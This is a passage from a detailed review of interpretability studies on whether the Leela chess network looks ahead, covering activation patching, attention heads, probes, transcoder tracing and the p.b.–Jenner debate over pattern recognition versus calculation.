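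Jenner told Filan that switching off a random other head entirely also has very little effect. This check is useful because it removes everything g6 receives from that head, but a random head is a weak comparison, since the researchers had picked L12H12 for its unusually large effect. A stricter test would copy the weight from the altered position instead of setting it to zero, or remove equally large weights that lead to g6 from other squares. The first experiment on the heads is somewhat reassuring, because it used outputs that Leela had produced for a real position and singled out the same head.

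A more serious limitation is that the 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square in most of the puzzles. When White sacrifices on g6 and Black captures there, for example, a weight from h4 to g6 connects the 3rd move to both the 1st and the 2nd. To separate these connections, the researchers looked at the 17% of puzzles, roughly 3,800, in which the squares differ.

The result did not hold in these positions. Removing the single weight from the 3rd-move target square to the 1st-move target square had less effect than removing the other 4,095. Removing the weight from the 3rd-move to the 2nd-move target square had even less, so the head had not simply switched to the opponent's move. Patching the whole head also had much less effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may do something different in these positions, and that some components may specialise in sacrifices. The evidence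 from this head therefore applies to lines in which the opponent captures on the square where the first piece landed, and does not establish a general mechanism for connecting future moves to present ones.

### Heads that follow the movement of the pieces

The researchers found another group of heads whose weights resemble the way pieces move. In a "knight head", each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away, and similar heads exist for bishops and rooks. They inspected the weights in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers. Leela seems to handle queen moves mainly by combining bishop and rook heads, since a queen can move like either piece.

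Such heads are unsurprising, because any chess network has to connect squares in this way to calculate which pieces attack which squares. Leela's input also already marks, for each square, the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found comparable features for kings, knights and bishops in a newer Leela network, using a method that breaks the network's computations into simpler parts.

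The researchers tested whether Leela also applies these heads to pieces that have not moved yet. If a rook on d4 is going to move to h4, a network that looks ahead has to work out, before the rook moves, that it would attack along the h-file from there. They blocked the information leaving the 3rd-move target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. For a rook move from d4 to h4, they would zero the weights from h4 to every square except d4 in all 29 rook heads. They would keep the weights from h4 to d4 so that the network could still represent the move itself.

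The example puzzle only illustrates the method. It ends with the 3rd move, but the researchers used longer lines for this test, where the 3rd move has consequences that still need to be calculated. Most of the puzzles are as short as the example, so the test covers a minority of them.

In 60% of these longer puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. That is much higher than the 10% for L12H12, but the intervention is also much larger. For a rook move, it removes 1,827 weights (63 in each of 29 heads) instead of one.

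Two comparisons make general damage an unlikely cause. The researchers blocked the same kind of information from a random square, and they blocked it from the 3rd-move target square in the heads for other pieces. Neither had much effect. The second comparison is more informative because it keeps the square the same and changes only the kind of movement. If h4 were important just because it lies near the king, the result probably wouldn't depend so much on whether the blocked heads follow rooks or knights.

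The test still can't show that the heads are tracking a rook in an imagined future position. They also process the current position, and a rook's lines through h4 would matter even to a network that had only learned to check whether the h-file is open. Jenner and colleagues say that these heads probably have many simpler functions, and that other heads are likely to take part in look-ahead without specialising in one piece.

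### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

The interventions show that the 3rd-move target square matters, but they don't show that its activation identifies the 3rd move. To test this, the researchers used a probe modelled on the attention head L12H12. If this head can find h4 by comparing the activations on h4 and g6, a probe that makes the same kind of comparison should find it too.

The probe receives the 1st-move target square, t₁, which one can read off from Leela's own choice of move. It gives every square y on the board a score,

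s_y = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_k)

Here t₃ is the 3rd-move target square, h_y contains the 768 activations on square y after a given layer, and the sum runs over all 64 squares k. Fitting the probe means finding the matrices U and V and the constant c. If h4 scores 5 points more than each of the other 63 squares, its probability is e⁵/(e⁵ + 63), or about 70%. (As printed, c is the same for every square and therefore cancels out.)

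The first formula has the same form as the one for the attention head. V corresponds to W_Q, which acts on the square that receives information, and U corresponds to W_K, which acts on the square that sends it. (The published formula for the head swaps W_Q and W_K, contradicting the paper's text, but this doesn't affect the probe.) Like the head's matrices, U and V reduce 768 numbers to 32. The researchers fitted U and V from scratch because training had not optimised L12H12 for this task. The head's weights also include a term that Leela computes from the whole board. The probe has no such term but still did well.

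A second probe finds the square the piece moves from. It has the same form as the first, with new matrices, and compares every square with t₃ instead of t₁. The researchers fitted it using the correct t₃, but in use it takes t₃ from the first probe's output. In the example, the first probe should output h4 and the second d4.

They fitted the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the remaining 30%. Accuracy for the 3rd-move target square mostly rose from layer to layer and reached 92% after layer 12. This figure is for the target square only, though the abstract describes it as predicting the move. Sandmann and colleagues got 90% on their own selection of puzzles.

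As a control, Jenner and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to a copy of Leela with random parameters. It reached 15% accuracy, well above the 1.6% expected from guessing randomly among 64 squares, so a probe can get part of the answer from the position even when the network is untrained. The much higher accuracy on the trained network, 92%, shows that the probe also relies on what Leela learned in training.

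However, a random network is a weak control for look-ahead. Training gives a network many useful features, such as which squares are undefended and which pieces can give check. A probe might combine these features to predict the 3rd move, even if the network never did so and chose its moves by rules of thumb. The filtering makes this easier because it leaves only puzzles in which the 3rd move is forced and unique. The experiments on Stockfish's network show that this is a real risk, since probes detected concepts that the network had no opportunity to learn.

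Other standard controls would not remove the doubt about whether the probe's 92% accuracy shows look-ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a tutorial with almost the same title as the study, mentions control tasks, which test whether a probe can also learn arbitrary labels. These would expose a probe that memorises, but testing on new puzzles already does that. A more relevant control would be a trained network that fails these puzzles, such as Little Demon 2, though its different design would require a different probe. One could also train a probe on Leela to predict a move that is equally hard to work out but irrelevant to the present choice. If it did as well as the probe for the 3rd move, the 92% accuracy would be weak evidence of look-ahead.

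The probe can also be used to intervene on Leela's activations. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction often harms Leela's play, but that random changes can harm it just as much. The researchers also have no result in which adding such a direction makes Leela prefer a different move. The future move can be decoded with the probe, but these attempts did not show that Leela uses the same representation. Jenner said that the probe alone would have been "very suggestive" but hard to interpret, and that the case depends on combining it with the other interventions. Those interventions are less obviously about future moves, but they show what Leela's output depends on.

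### Future moves or learned patterns?

The three lines of evidence support one another because they involve the same squares. The target square of a move two moves away affects the network's output, supplies information to a prominent attention head, and can be identified by a probe. These results are hard to explain unless the network has information about that move. Whether this amounts to look-ahead depends on how the network gets that information.

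A reader of the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that Leela may have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. In the example, it could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, White controls g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can return to h6 and block the check. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching h4 would harm its choice of move even though it never follows the line from one position to the next. The reader concluded that these methods could not distinguish this kind of pattern recognition from look-ahead, even in principle.

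Jenner replied that patterns and algorithms are ends of a spectrum. A network might recognize the pattern only on these exact squares, or also its mirror image on the other side of the board. It might have learned something more general, such as that the pawn on h7 does not really protect g6 because capturing there opens the file to the king. The more general the pattern, the more it resembles an algorithm. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle.

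The best argument that Leela's method is far from simple memorisation is that the same components work in many different positions. L12H12 connects whichever squares play the roles of h4 and g6 in a given puzzle, at least when there is a sacrifice. The probe also uses one pair of matrices for all puzzles and all kinds of piece. If Leela had a separate detector for every tactical pattern, there would be no obvious reason for the detectors to mark the next move's square in the same way. They could still do so, because a common format would make their output easier for later layers to use.

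The reader's main point was that a player who calculates can find a mate in an arrangement they have never seen, while a player who relies on patterns needs to have met something similar. The reader proposed training a network to choose moves and also to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. The training data for predicting mates would leave out one type of mate. A network that looks ahead could still recognise such a mate by following its own moves to the final position.

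Jenner expected the network to pass this test if the missing type was narrow, but was less sure it would if the type was broad. Even a pass would be ambiguous, because two outputs that share most of a network might generalise together for other reasons. The patching and probing experiments don't settle this disagreement, because they used the same broad range of tactics that was in Leela's training data.

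### What the study claims

Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela has learned to look ahead in certain positions, and that this plays an important part in its choice of move in many tactically complex ones. They called their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the June 2024 preprint, and "clear evidence" in the version published at NeurIPS later that year. The later wording fits the results better, since an existence proof would have to rule out patterns as the explanation.

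Jenner and colleagues found some likely components of Leela's algorithm but do not claim to know the whole algorithm, including how it gets from the position to the rook move and then to the knight move. They also looked only for the correct line and did not test whether Leela compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to alternative lines and to moves further ahead, and Sandmann and colleagues repeated them on puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

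It is also unknown how much look-ahead contributes to Leela's strength. In the comments on their post, Jenner and colleagues say that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions than in the selected puzzles, but they did not measure this. Much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always takes place, because a network would have difficulty switching it off completely. In ordinary positions, rules of thumb may already lead to the right move, in which case blocking the look-ahead would have no effect that these experiments could detect.

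## How far ahead does Leela look, and does it compare alternatives?

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles with one clearly best line of play and looked only for its third move. Their results don't show whether Leela represents moves further ahead or compares alternative lines. They point out in their post that Leela could follow a single promising line and, if it turned out badly, switch to a move that looks safe by rule of thumb, which would be look-ahead without search.

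In a position where White can force mate by starting with either a knight move or a rook move, researchers could block Leela's information about the mate that follows the knight move. If Leela had considered only that line, its estimate of White's winning chances should fall. If it had compared both lines, it should switch to the rook move and keep the same estimate, because one mate is enough to win. In that case, the estimate should fall only when researchers block the information about both mates.

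Jenner told Filan that the team had briefly tried something like this on a few puzzles. Leela's evaluation stayed high when they intervened on one of two winning first moves and dropped when they intervened on both. The team never turned this into a proper experiment because suitable puzzles are hard to find automatically.

A larger version of the test would have to account for probabilities levelling off near 100%. Suppose a network only adds up signs of an attack, without comparing lines. Its log odds of winning are −2 without a mating attack, and each attack adds 5. It then estimates a 99.97% chance of winning with both attacks, 95% with one and 12% with neither, which looks much like Jenner's result. But each block lowers this network's log odds by 5, while the log odds of a network that takes the better of two lines would stay the same after the first block and fall by 5 after the second.

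### Up to seven moves ahead

Cruz extended the experiments on the same Leela network to the 5th and 7th moves. Since Leela seemed to treat sacrifices differently from other tactics, Cruz first sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. Each puzzle gets a label with one digit per move. Moves to the same square share a digit, and each new square gets the next unused digit. The puzzle with the knight sacrifice is labeled 112, because the knight and the pawn that takes it both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent captures two of the player's pieces, on different squares, before the player's last move.

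Cruz patched the target squares one at a time, as in the original study. The effect of the last move's square depended on how the final three moves were related:

| Final three moves | 3-move puzzles | 5-move puzzles | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent captures the piece that just moved, player then moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three moves go to different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
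| Player moves to the square the opponent just moved to | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

For the 3rd move, Jenner and colleagues found an average effect of 1.88 in log odds at layer 10. Cruz graphs the effects of later moves separately for each group of puzzles and gives no average for each depth, so there is no single rate at which the effects shrink. Between the 3rd and the 5th move, the type of line seems to matter at least as much as the distance. By the 7th move, the effect is small in most groups, and Cruz places that move near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

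The probe results are similar. In one group of 7-move puzzles, the probes' accuracy fell with each successive move by the player, and for the 7th move it was only slightly higher than that of probes on a network with random parameters. The claim that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead therefore rests on two weak effects, while the evidence for the 5th move is much stronger.

Part of the decline may come from the choice of puzzles. Long lines are rare, so Cruz relaxed the filters to collect about 2,200 seven-move puzzles. The weak network could now give the right first move a probability of up to 20%, and Leela only had to favour the first three moves of the solution. In some of these puzzles, a good rule of thumb is probably enough to find the first move, or Leela probably doesn't compute how the line ends.

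The evidence is less clear for the opponent's moves. A separate 2nd-move or 4th-move square had no significant direct effect in any group, although probes could read both. In puzzles where all five moves go to different squares, the 4th move was harder to read than the 5th. A player who calculates step by step has to settle on the opponent's reply before choosing an answer to it. Leela may instead represent its own plan directly and treat the replies as conditions the plan has to meet.

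### The same heads at different depths

L12H12, the attention head that linked the 3rd move to the 1st in the original study, is also active in longer lines. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the 5th-move square to the 1st-move and 3rd-move squares. In a few puzzle groups, it also carries a little information from the 7th-move square to the 1st-move square. The head appears to respond to the same arrangement, a capture followed by a move elsewhere, whether it occurs at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. Cruz takes this as a sign of a general mechanism, and it makes a separate detector for each depth less likely.

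The rule has exceptions. Cruz names two groups of 5-move puzzles, 12334 and 12344, in which the head does not behave as expected. In 3-move puzzles of types 122 and 123, no single head has a strong effect, whereas patching L12H12 in 112 puzzles lowers the log odds by 0.73, the largest effect of any head in the 3-move groups.

Different heads also seem to serve different kinds of tactics. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate. L12H17 matters mainly in longer lines that do not end in mate, where it moves information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's. L13H3 has a similar but smaller role. These differences suggest that Leela's look-ahead includes machinery for particular tactics, since a general procedure could play out any line and then evaluate the final position, with no obvious need for different heads for different tactics.

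### What can a network calculate in 15 layers?

Leela passes through each of its 15 layers once per position. If every layer advanced a line by one move, no line could be longer than 15 moves, and in practice it would be shorter because some layers are used for other computations. Attention allows a faster method. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) examines small transformers that learned to tell whether one point in a graph leads to another. These transformers store a list, for each point, of the points it can reach, and each layer merges lists. If A's list contains B, a layer can add everything on B's list to A's in one step, so the reach grows exponentially with the number of layers.

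In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), two-layer networks were over 99% accurate for points less than 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks for points less than 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with k layers can check what lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which would be 4,097 steps for 15 layers.

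These networks receive the whole graph as input, whereas Leela receives one position and would have to construct all the others. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are 27,000 possible sequences of three moves and about 22 billion of seven. Leela has only 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers at each layer to represent everything. It could not list every sequence even a few moves ahead, so it has to select a few lines some other way, presumably using learned patterns. The graph studies also suggest that search methods are hard to learn. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, training became more difficult as the graphs grew, and larger models did not help.

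The fixed number of layers also limits how Leela could compare lines. MCTS can try a line, find a flaw, and go back to try another as often as time allows, but Leela cannot return to an earlier layer. Only two layers remain after L12H12 delivers its information. If Leela compares lines, it must process them mostly in parallel.

### Two first moves that Leela likes about equally

To test for such parallel work, Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30% each, and one of them was the solution. Leela also had to give each later move in both lines a probability of at least 70%. The two first moves and the two third moves had to land on four different squares, and the solution could not be a checkmate. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

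When Cruz patched the target square of the first move in line B, Leela shifted towards A, and it often did the same when Cruz patched the square of the third move. Patching the corresponding squares in line A likewise shifted Leela towards B. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and the four groups for which Cruz shows results contain only 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

This is good evidence that Leela can represent the continuation of more than one candidate move. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares them, because the probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's probability raises the others. For example, if A and B each have 45% and all other moves share the remaining 10%, a patch that lowers B's score by 2 and leaves A's score unchanged raises A to 74% and its log odds by 1.23. This looks like a switch to the alternative, but it comes entirely from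 B's lower score. Measuring A's score before the network converts the scores into probabilities would test for this. If that score also rose, the two lines would be interacting inside the network.

L12H12 gave mixed results on this point. In positions with two lines that both involve a sacrifice, it moved information from the 3rd move to the 1st within each line, but not significantly between the lines. Cruz also looked for positions in which Leela's two top moves both lead to mate in this way, found none on Lichess, and composed a few. In these, the head did connect the 3rd move of one line to the 1st move of the other. That could be part of a comparison, or the head may simply fail to distinguish two similar mates. It is hard to tell from so few positions.

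### Replacing Leela's modules with more readable ones

Cruz had to decide in advance which squares and moves to examine. Lin and colleagues tried to trace everything that contributes to the choice of a move in BT4, a newer Leela network with 15 layers, 32 heads per layer and 1,024 numbers per square.

Besides its attention module, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each square separately. The individual neurons of an MLP are hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for each module that computes nearly the same output from parts with clearer meanings, which they call features. The substitute for an MLP is a transcoder:

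z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Here x is the module's input on one square, and z is a list of 16,384 features. Top-K keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. The output ŷ is a weighted sum of those 30. Lorsa, the substitute for an attention module, similarly has 16,384 very small attention heads, only 30 of which are active on any square. Each head carries a single number from other squares.

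Lin and colleagues trained these substitutes on activations from about 800 million squares, the number in 12.5 million positions. In every module, the substitute's average error was less than 0.3 times the size of the original output, and it explained more than 60% of the variance. The substitutes are fair approximations, but they can miss a good deal. They were least accurate for attention in the middle layers, which in T82 are the layers where the squares of future moves mattered most. The researchers report no test of BT4 playing with all its modules replaced. They use the substitutes to find features and then make their changes in the original network, so errors do not build up from layer to layer. However, the trace will still omit anything the substitutes miss.

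Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05. The researchers also wrote and checked rules for some features. One feature responds only to the opponent's knights. Another responds to mating threats by the opponent's queen. Its rule held in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active for only 10% of such threats.

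To trace a move, the researchers remove one active feature at a time and measure how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and link two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than 10%. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

### A mate in one that BT4 almost overlooks

In the position that Lin and colleagues describe in most detail, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, where a bishop on d3 protects it. Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because a knight on g7 blocks its path. BT4 assigns a probability of only 28.8% to the mating move, and 35.8% to capturing the knight with a pawn.

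| Change | Probability of the mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the bishop's information from d3 to h7 in three features | 23.4% |
| Subtract these three features at double strength | 0.7% |
| Activate the "defended by a rook" feature on h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |

Changing the bishop and rook features has the effects we would expect if BT4 uses them to judge whether the queen is safe on h7. The fall to 0.7% is less informative, because subtracting a feature twice does more than remove it and may produce activations that never occur in play.

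The effect of the g2 pawn is odd because the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues trace the effect to features for defence. Without the pawn, BT4 seems to treat the white queen on h3 as unprotected and becomes more likely to move it. They conclude that BT4 had given too much weight to defence. A player who had seen the mate would not care whether the queen was protected on h3. In this position, at least, BT4 seems to add up signs of attack and defence without playing out the capture and finding that it ends the game. The position is unusual, however, as BT4 solves 99.6% of Lichess mate-in-one puzzles.

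Another trace is closer to look-ahead. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, features for a rook attack are active on h4, and a Lorsa feature in the last layer passes this information to g6. This agrees with the results for T82, even though BT4 is a different network and the method did not require the researchers to pick h4 in advance. But the trace covers only one position, which they chose because of the earlier study.

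### Does working in parallel amount to search?

Lin and colleagues claim that BT4 reasons about different moves in parallel. They base this on three measures of the pathways for BT4's top two moves.

*Path overlap* is the number of features that two pathways share, divided by the number that appear in either. With 100 features in each pathway, the average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. It was 1.63% when BT4 strongly preferred one move, 8.39% when it was undecided and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Random sets of features would overlap by 0.17%.

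*Path cohesion* measures how much removing a feature changes later features in the same pathway, and *path coupling* measures how much it changes features in the other move's pathway. When BT4 strongly preferred one move, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling 1.8%. Cohesion was higher than coupling in every other group too.

The measures show that BT4 handles its candidate moves largely separately, so it does not concentrate on one move and ignore the rest until the end. But as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, the design of the output favours this separation, since each move's score comes from just two squares. A network that judged every move by rules of thumb, without representing any future position, could also have low overlap, high cohesion and low coupling.

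Sandmann and colleagues traced changes of preference between layers in T82, but these are equally ambiguous. The network might be switching from one line to another, or separate scores might just be growing at different speeds.

Internal search requires following more than one line and comparing them. Cruz's positions with two good first moves provide some evidence that Leela follows more than one line. The only comparison the experiments clearly show is the final step, in which the network turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities, as every policy network does. One could call this a shallow, selective form of search, but it would be misleading to suggest that anyone has found a small version of MCTS inside Leela.

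### The argument for pattern recognition

In September 2024, the reader who had argued that Leela may recognise patterns several moves long tested this idea in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The reader, who writes as p.b., uses "search" to mean making moves in one's head and evaluating the resulting position, which chess players call calculation.

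To see whether Leela can do this in unfamiliar positions, p.b. used composed chess problems. These look unlike ordinary games, and their composers design them to be hard to solve by guessing. From 193,704 problems on the website of the German problem society Schwalbe, p.b. kept 54,424 that followed the normal rules and had a solution that Stockfish confirmed. In many of these, White is already winning and only has to find the fastest mate, which Leela never learned to do. The final set has 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move, including 1,274 in which White mates in fewer than ten moves.

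Leela's policy chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. The post then compares this with the value head's estimate of Leela's winning chances. If Leela finds the move by calculating the mate, that estimate should also be high. If it has only matched a promising pattern, the estimate may be moderate or low.

Leela's estimated probability of winning averaged only around 40% for the mates it solved, however long they were, and around 30% for those it missed. When White was far enough behind in material, the estimate fell to about zero even though Leela had picked the winning move. Leela also solved longer mates more often than short ones, whereas people and engines that calculate find longer mates harder. From these results, p.b. infers that Leela recognises tactical motifs that might combine into a winning attack, without working out whether they do.

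### Replies and common ground

Jenner replied that these problems are probably so hard that Leela often finds the first move by luck, because it looks natural. The original study's filter was meant to exclude such cases. Jenner predicted that the same interventions would have smaller effects on the composed problems, and that Leela would often get later moves wrong even after a correct first move. On this view, the post examines positions where look-ahead fails, which does not contradict the evidence that it works elsewhere. According to p.b., filtering with a weak network would have led to the opposite complaint, that the test used only problems that such networks are bad at.

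The finding about length is the easier one to answer. As p.b. points out, composers of short mates have few moves in which to be clever, so they tend to make the first one surprising. Length and difficulty therefore do not go together as they do in games. On mates from Lichess, Lin and colleagues found the decline that p.b. would expect from calculation:

| Mate in | Moves by both sides | Solved by BT4 |
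|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 9 | 70.7% |

These figures are not decisive, because Lin and colleagues do not specify whether BT4 had to find only the first move or the whole solution. If it had to find every move, longer mates would give it more chances to go wrong. In that case, if a mate in five is as hard as any other mate in four once the first move has been found, BT4 would have found the first move in 70.7/77.6, or 91%, of the mates in five, compared with 87% of the mates in four and 92% of the mates in three. Its success rate on the first move would then not decline steadily as the mates got longer.

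The low estimates for solved mates are harder to dismiss. A mate in two takes three moves, counting both sides, and that is the distance at which the evidence for look-ahead is strongest. Leela was not much more confident about the short mates than about the long ones, as it should have been if it had a method of looking three moves ahead that worked in any position. The method therefore either does not carry over well to unusual positions or has too little influence on the evaluation there.

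Tests of another network suggest that it can handle moderately unfamiliar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish on data that excluded all positions with, for example, three white queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. It solved 54.7% of puzzles with such material, against 58.8% of ordinary ones. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, its move matched Stockfish's only 2% of the time, although White probably has many equally good moves there. Neither result shows how the network chooses its moves, because familiar tactics still work with an extra queen on the board.

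By the end of their exchange, p.b. and Jenner disagreed more about how to describe Leela than about how it works. In p.b.'s view, training should reach a turning point at which a network discards much of its stored knowledge because a general algorithm has made it unnecessary, and Leela has not reached that point. Jenner was unsure that such a point exists, but agreed that most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, and found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. According to p.b., the results are compatible with Leela relying mostly on patterns, with look-ahead occasionally helping.

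Such mixtures also occur outside chess. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, a one-layer network learned a mix of algorithm and heuristic even for the simple task of finding which points in a graph are connected.

As a further test, p.b. suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one of the kings. A network with a general method of looking ahead should learn them quickly, since the pieces move as usual and only the goal changes. Jenner expected Leela to learn them faster than a new network would, but mainly because it could reuse patterns it had already learned.

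## Why does Leela sometimes find the winning move and play another?

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead on puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela's earlier layers solve some puzzles that the complete network gets wrong. The revised version of their study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, argues that look-ahead finds the winning move in these puzzles, and that the last layers then override it with a preference for safe play.

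### Reading a move from an earlier layer

The researchers used the logit lens to read a preferred move from each layer. This is simple in networks whose layers only add to a running total, because the total after layer 10 has the same format as the total after the last layer. Leela's layers also normalise the total each time they add to it. Layer normalisation takes the 768 numbers on a square, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and offset β:

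LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Each of Leela's layers applies it twice:

h′ = LN(α · h + attention(h))

h_next = LN(α · h′ + MLP(h′))

Here h is the activation that enters the layer and α is a constant of about 2.34. If the researchers skipped the normalisations in layers 11 to 14, the policy head would receive the activations of layer 10 on the wrong scale. They therefore keep the normalisations but set the later layers' attention outputs, MLP outputs and offsets β to zero. The constant α then has no effect, because normalising removes any common factor, and the later layers only rescale the 768 numbers. Keeping the offsets would have changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

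Other researchers train a separate decoder for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. Sandmann and colleagues avoided this because such a decoder would learn to remove the disagreements they wanted to study. However, their own method relies on a policy head that training adapted to layer 14 only, so a poor move at layer 6 may mean that the layer stores good information in a format the head cannot use.

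They then let the 16 readings, one from the input and one from each layer, play a tournament with 400 games per pairing.

| Reading taken after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 4 | 908 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (output) | 2268 |

Playing strength hardly rises from layer 5 to layer 11, but the last three layers add 1,151 Elo points. The final layer alone adds 598, enough for an expected score of about 97% against moves read out from the layer before it.

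Leela's ranking of the legal moves also settles late. In 10,000 positions from games between engines, the rankings from the first layers correlated negatively with the final ranking, and the correlation stayed low until about layer 12. In GPT-2, an early language model, the ranking of possible next words by contrast approaches the final one almost steadily from layer to layer.

### A mate in two that drops from 88% to 6%

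A puzzle is forgotten if the correct first move ranks first at some earlier layer but not at the output. In one example, Black's queen on h3 can capture on f1 with check and force mate on the next move. Every other move leaves Black at least four pawns behind, according to Stockfish.

| After layer | Queen takes f1 (mates) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
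| 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

Leela retreats the queen to c8, a move that had almost no probability before layer 13. The value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning in the puzzle position, but 99.8% once the queen has taken on f1. A program that tried each move and compared the resulting evaluations would have found the mate. It would also have found the correct move in most forgotten puzzles, since the value head rates the position after that move higher in 97.0% of them.

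The researchers collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from Lichess. They required the weak network to give the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. Leela also had to give each of the solver's later moves more than 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Leela therefore misses the first move in these puzzles but can find the rest of the combination after it.

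The definition depends only on which move ranks first, so it includes near-ties. In another published example, a queen sacrifice that forces mate ends at 36.0%, just behind a pawn move at 36.1%.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. Activation patching was possible in 5,597 of them. Patching the target squares of the 1st move and of the solver's later moves again had much larger effects than patching other squares. The researchers counted look-ahead as present when patching the 3rd-move target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares, and 85.9% of the puzzles met this criterion.

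The researchers zeroed the weight between the two target squares in L12H12, the attention head that links the 3rd move to the 1st. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles, much as Jenner and colleagues had found in solved ones. In 61.6% of puzzles, removing this one weight had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the mate in two, removing it lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Two more heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, L12H17 and L13H3, behaved similarly, while two in layer 11 had no visible effect.

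On "forgotten" puzzles, where Leela finds the winning move but plays another, probes identified the target square of the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of the gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a network with random parameters were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles.

These results show that the network represents the continuation of a move it does not play. Anyone who assumed that the look-ahead components decide Leela's move would predict the wrong move in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the network computes the correct solution but does not use it. This is true only if look-ahead is why the correct move ranked first at the earlier layer.

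### A computed solution or a lucky guess?

In the mate in two, the correct move already leads after layer 0, with 45.7%. The squares have exchanged information only once by then, so the network is very unlikely to have worked out a mate. The other moves it favours are three other queen captures, all of which lose. The simplest explanation is that the first layers rate captures highly and one of these happens to be right.

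In layer 12, by contrast, the mating capture rises from 60.3% to 88.3%, while the losing capture on h2, which also gives check, falls from 23.3% to 3.3%. A general bias toward captures and checks would not explain why one rises and the other falls. L12H12 also delivers its information in this layer, so in this puzzle a guess may have turned into something closer to a calculated result before the last two layers reversed it.

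To estimate how often look-ahead is responsible, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which it was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. They removed weights in the look-ahead heads and checked whether the move kept its place.

| Weights set to zero | Correct move loses first place |
|---|---|
| L12H12, from the 3rd-move to the 1st-move square | 29.9% |
| L12H12, all 4,095 others | 9.8% |
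| L12H12, only the largest other weight | 5.8% |
| L12H12 and L13H3, from the 3rd-move to the 1st-move square | 44.4% |
| L12H12 and L13H3, the largest other weight in each | 7.5% |

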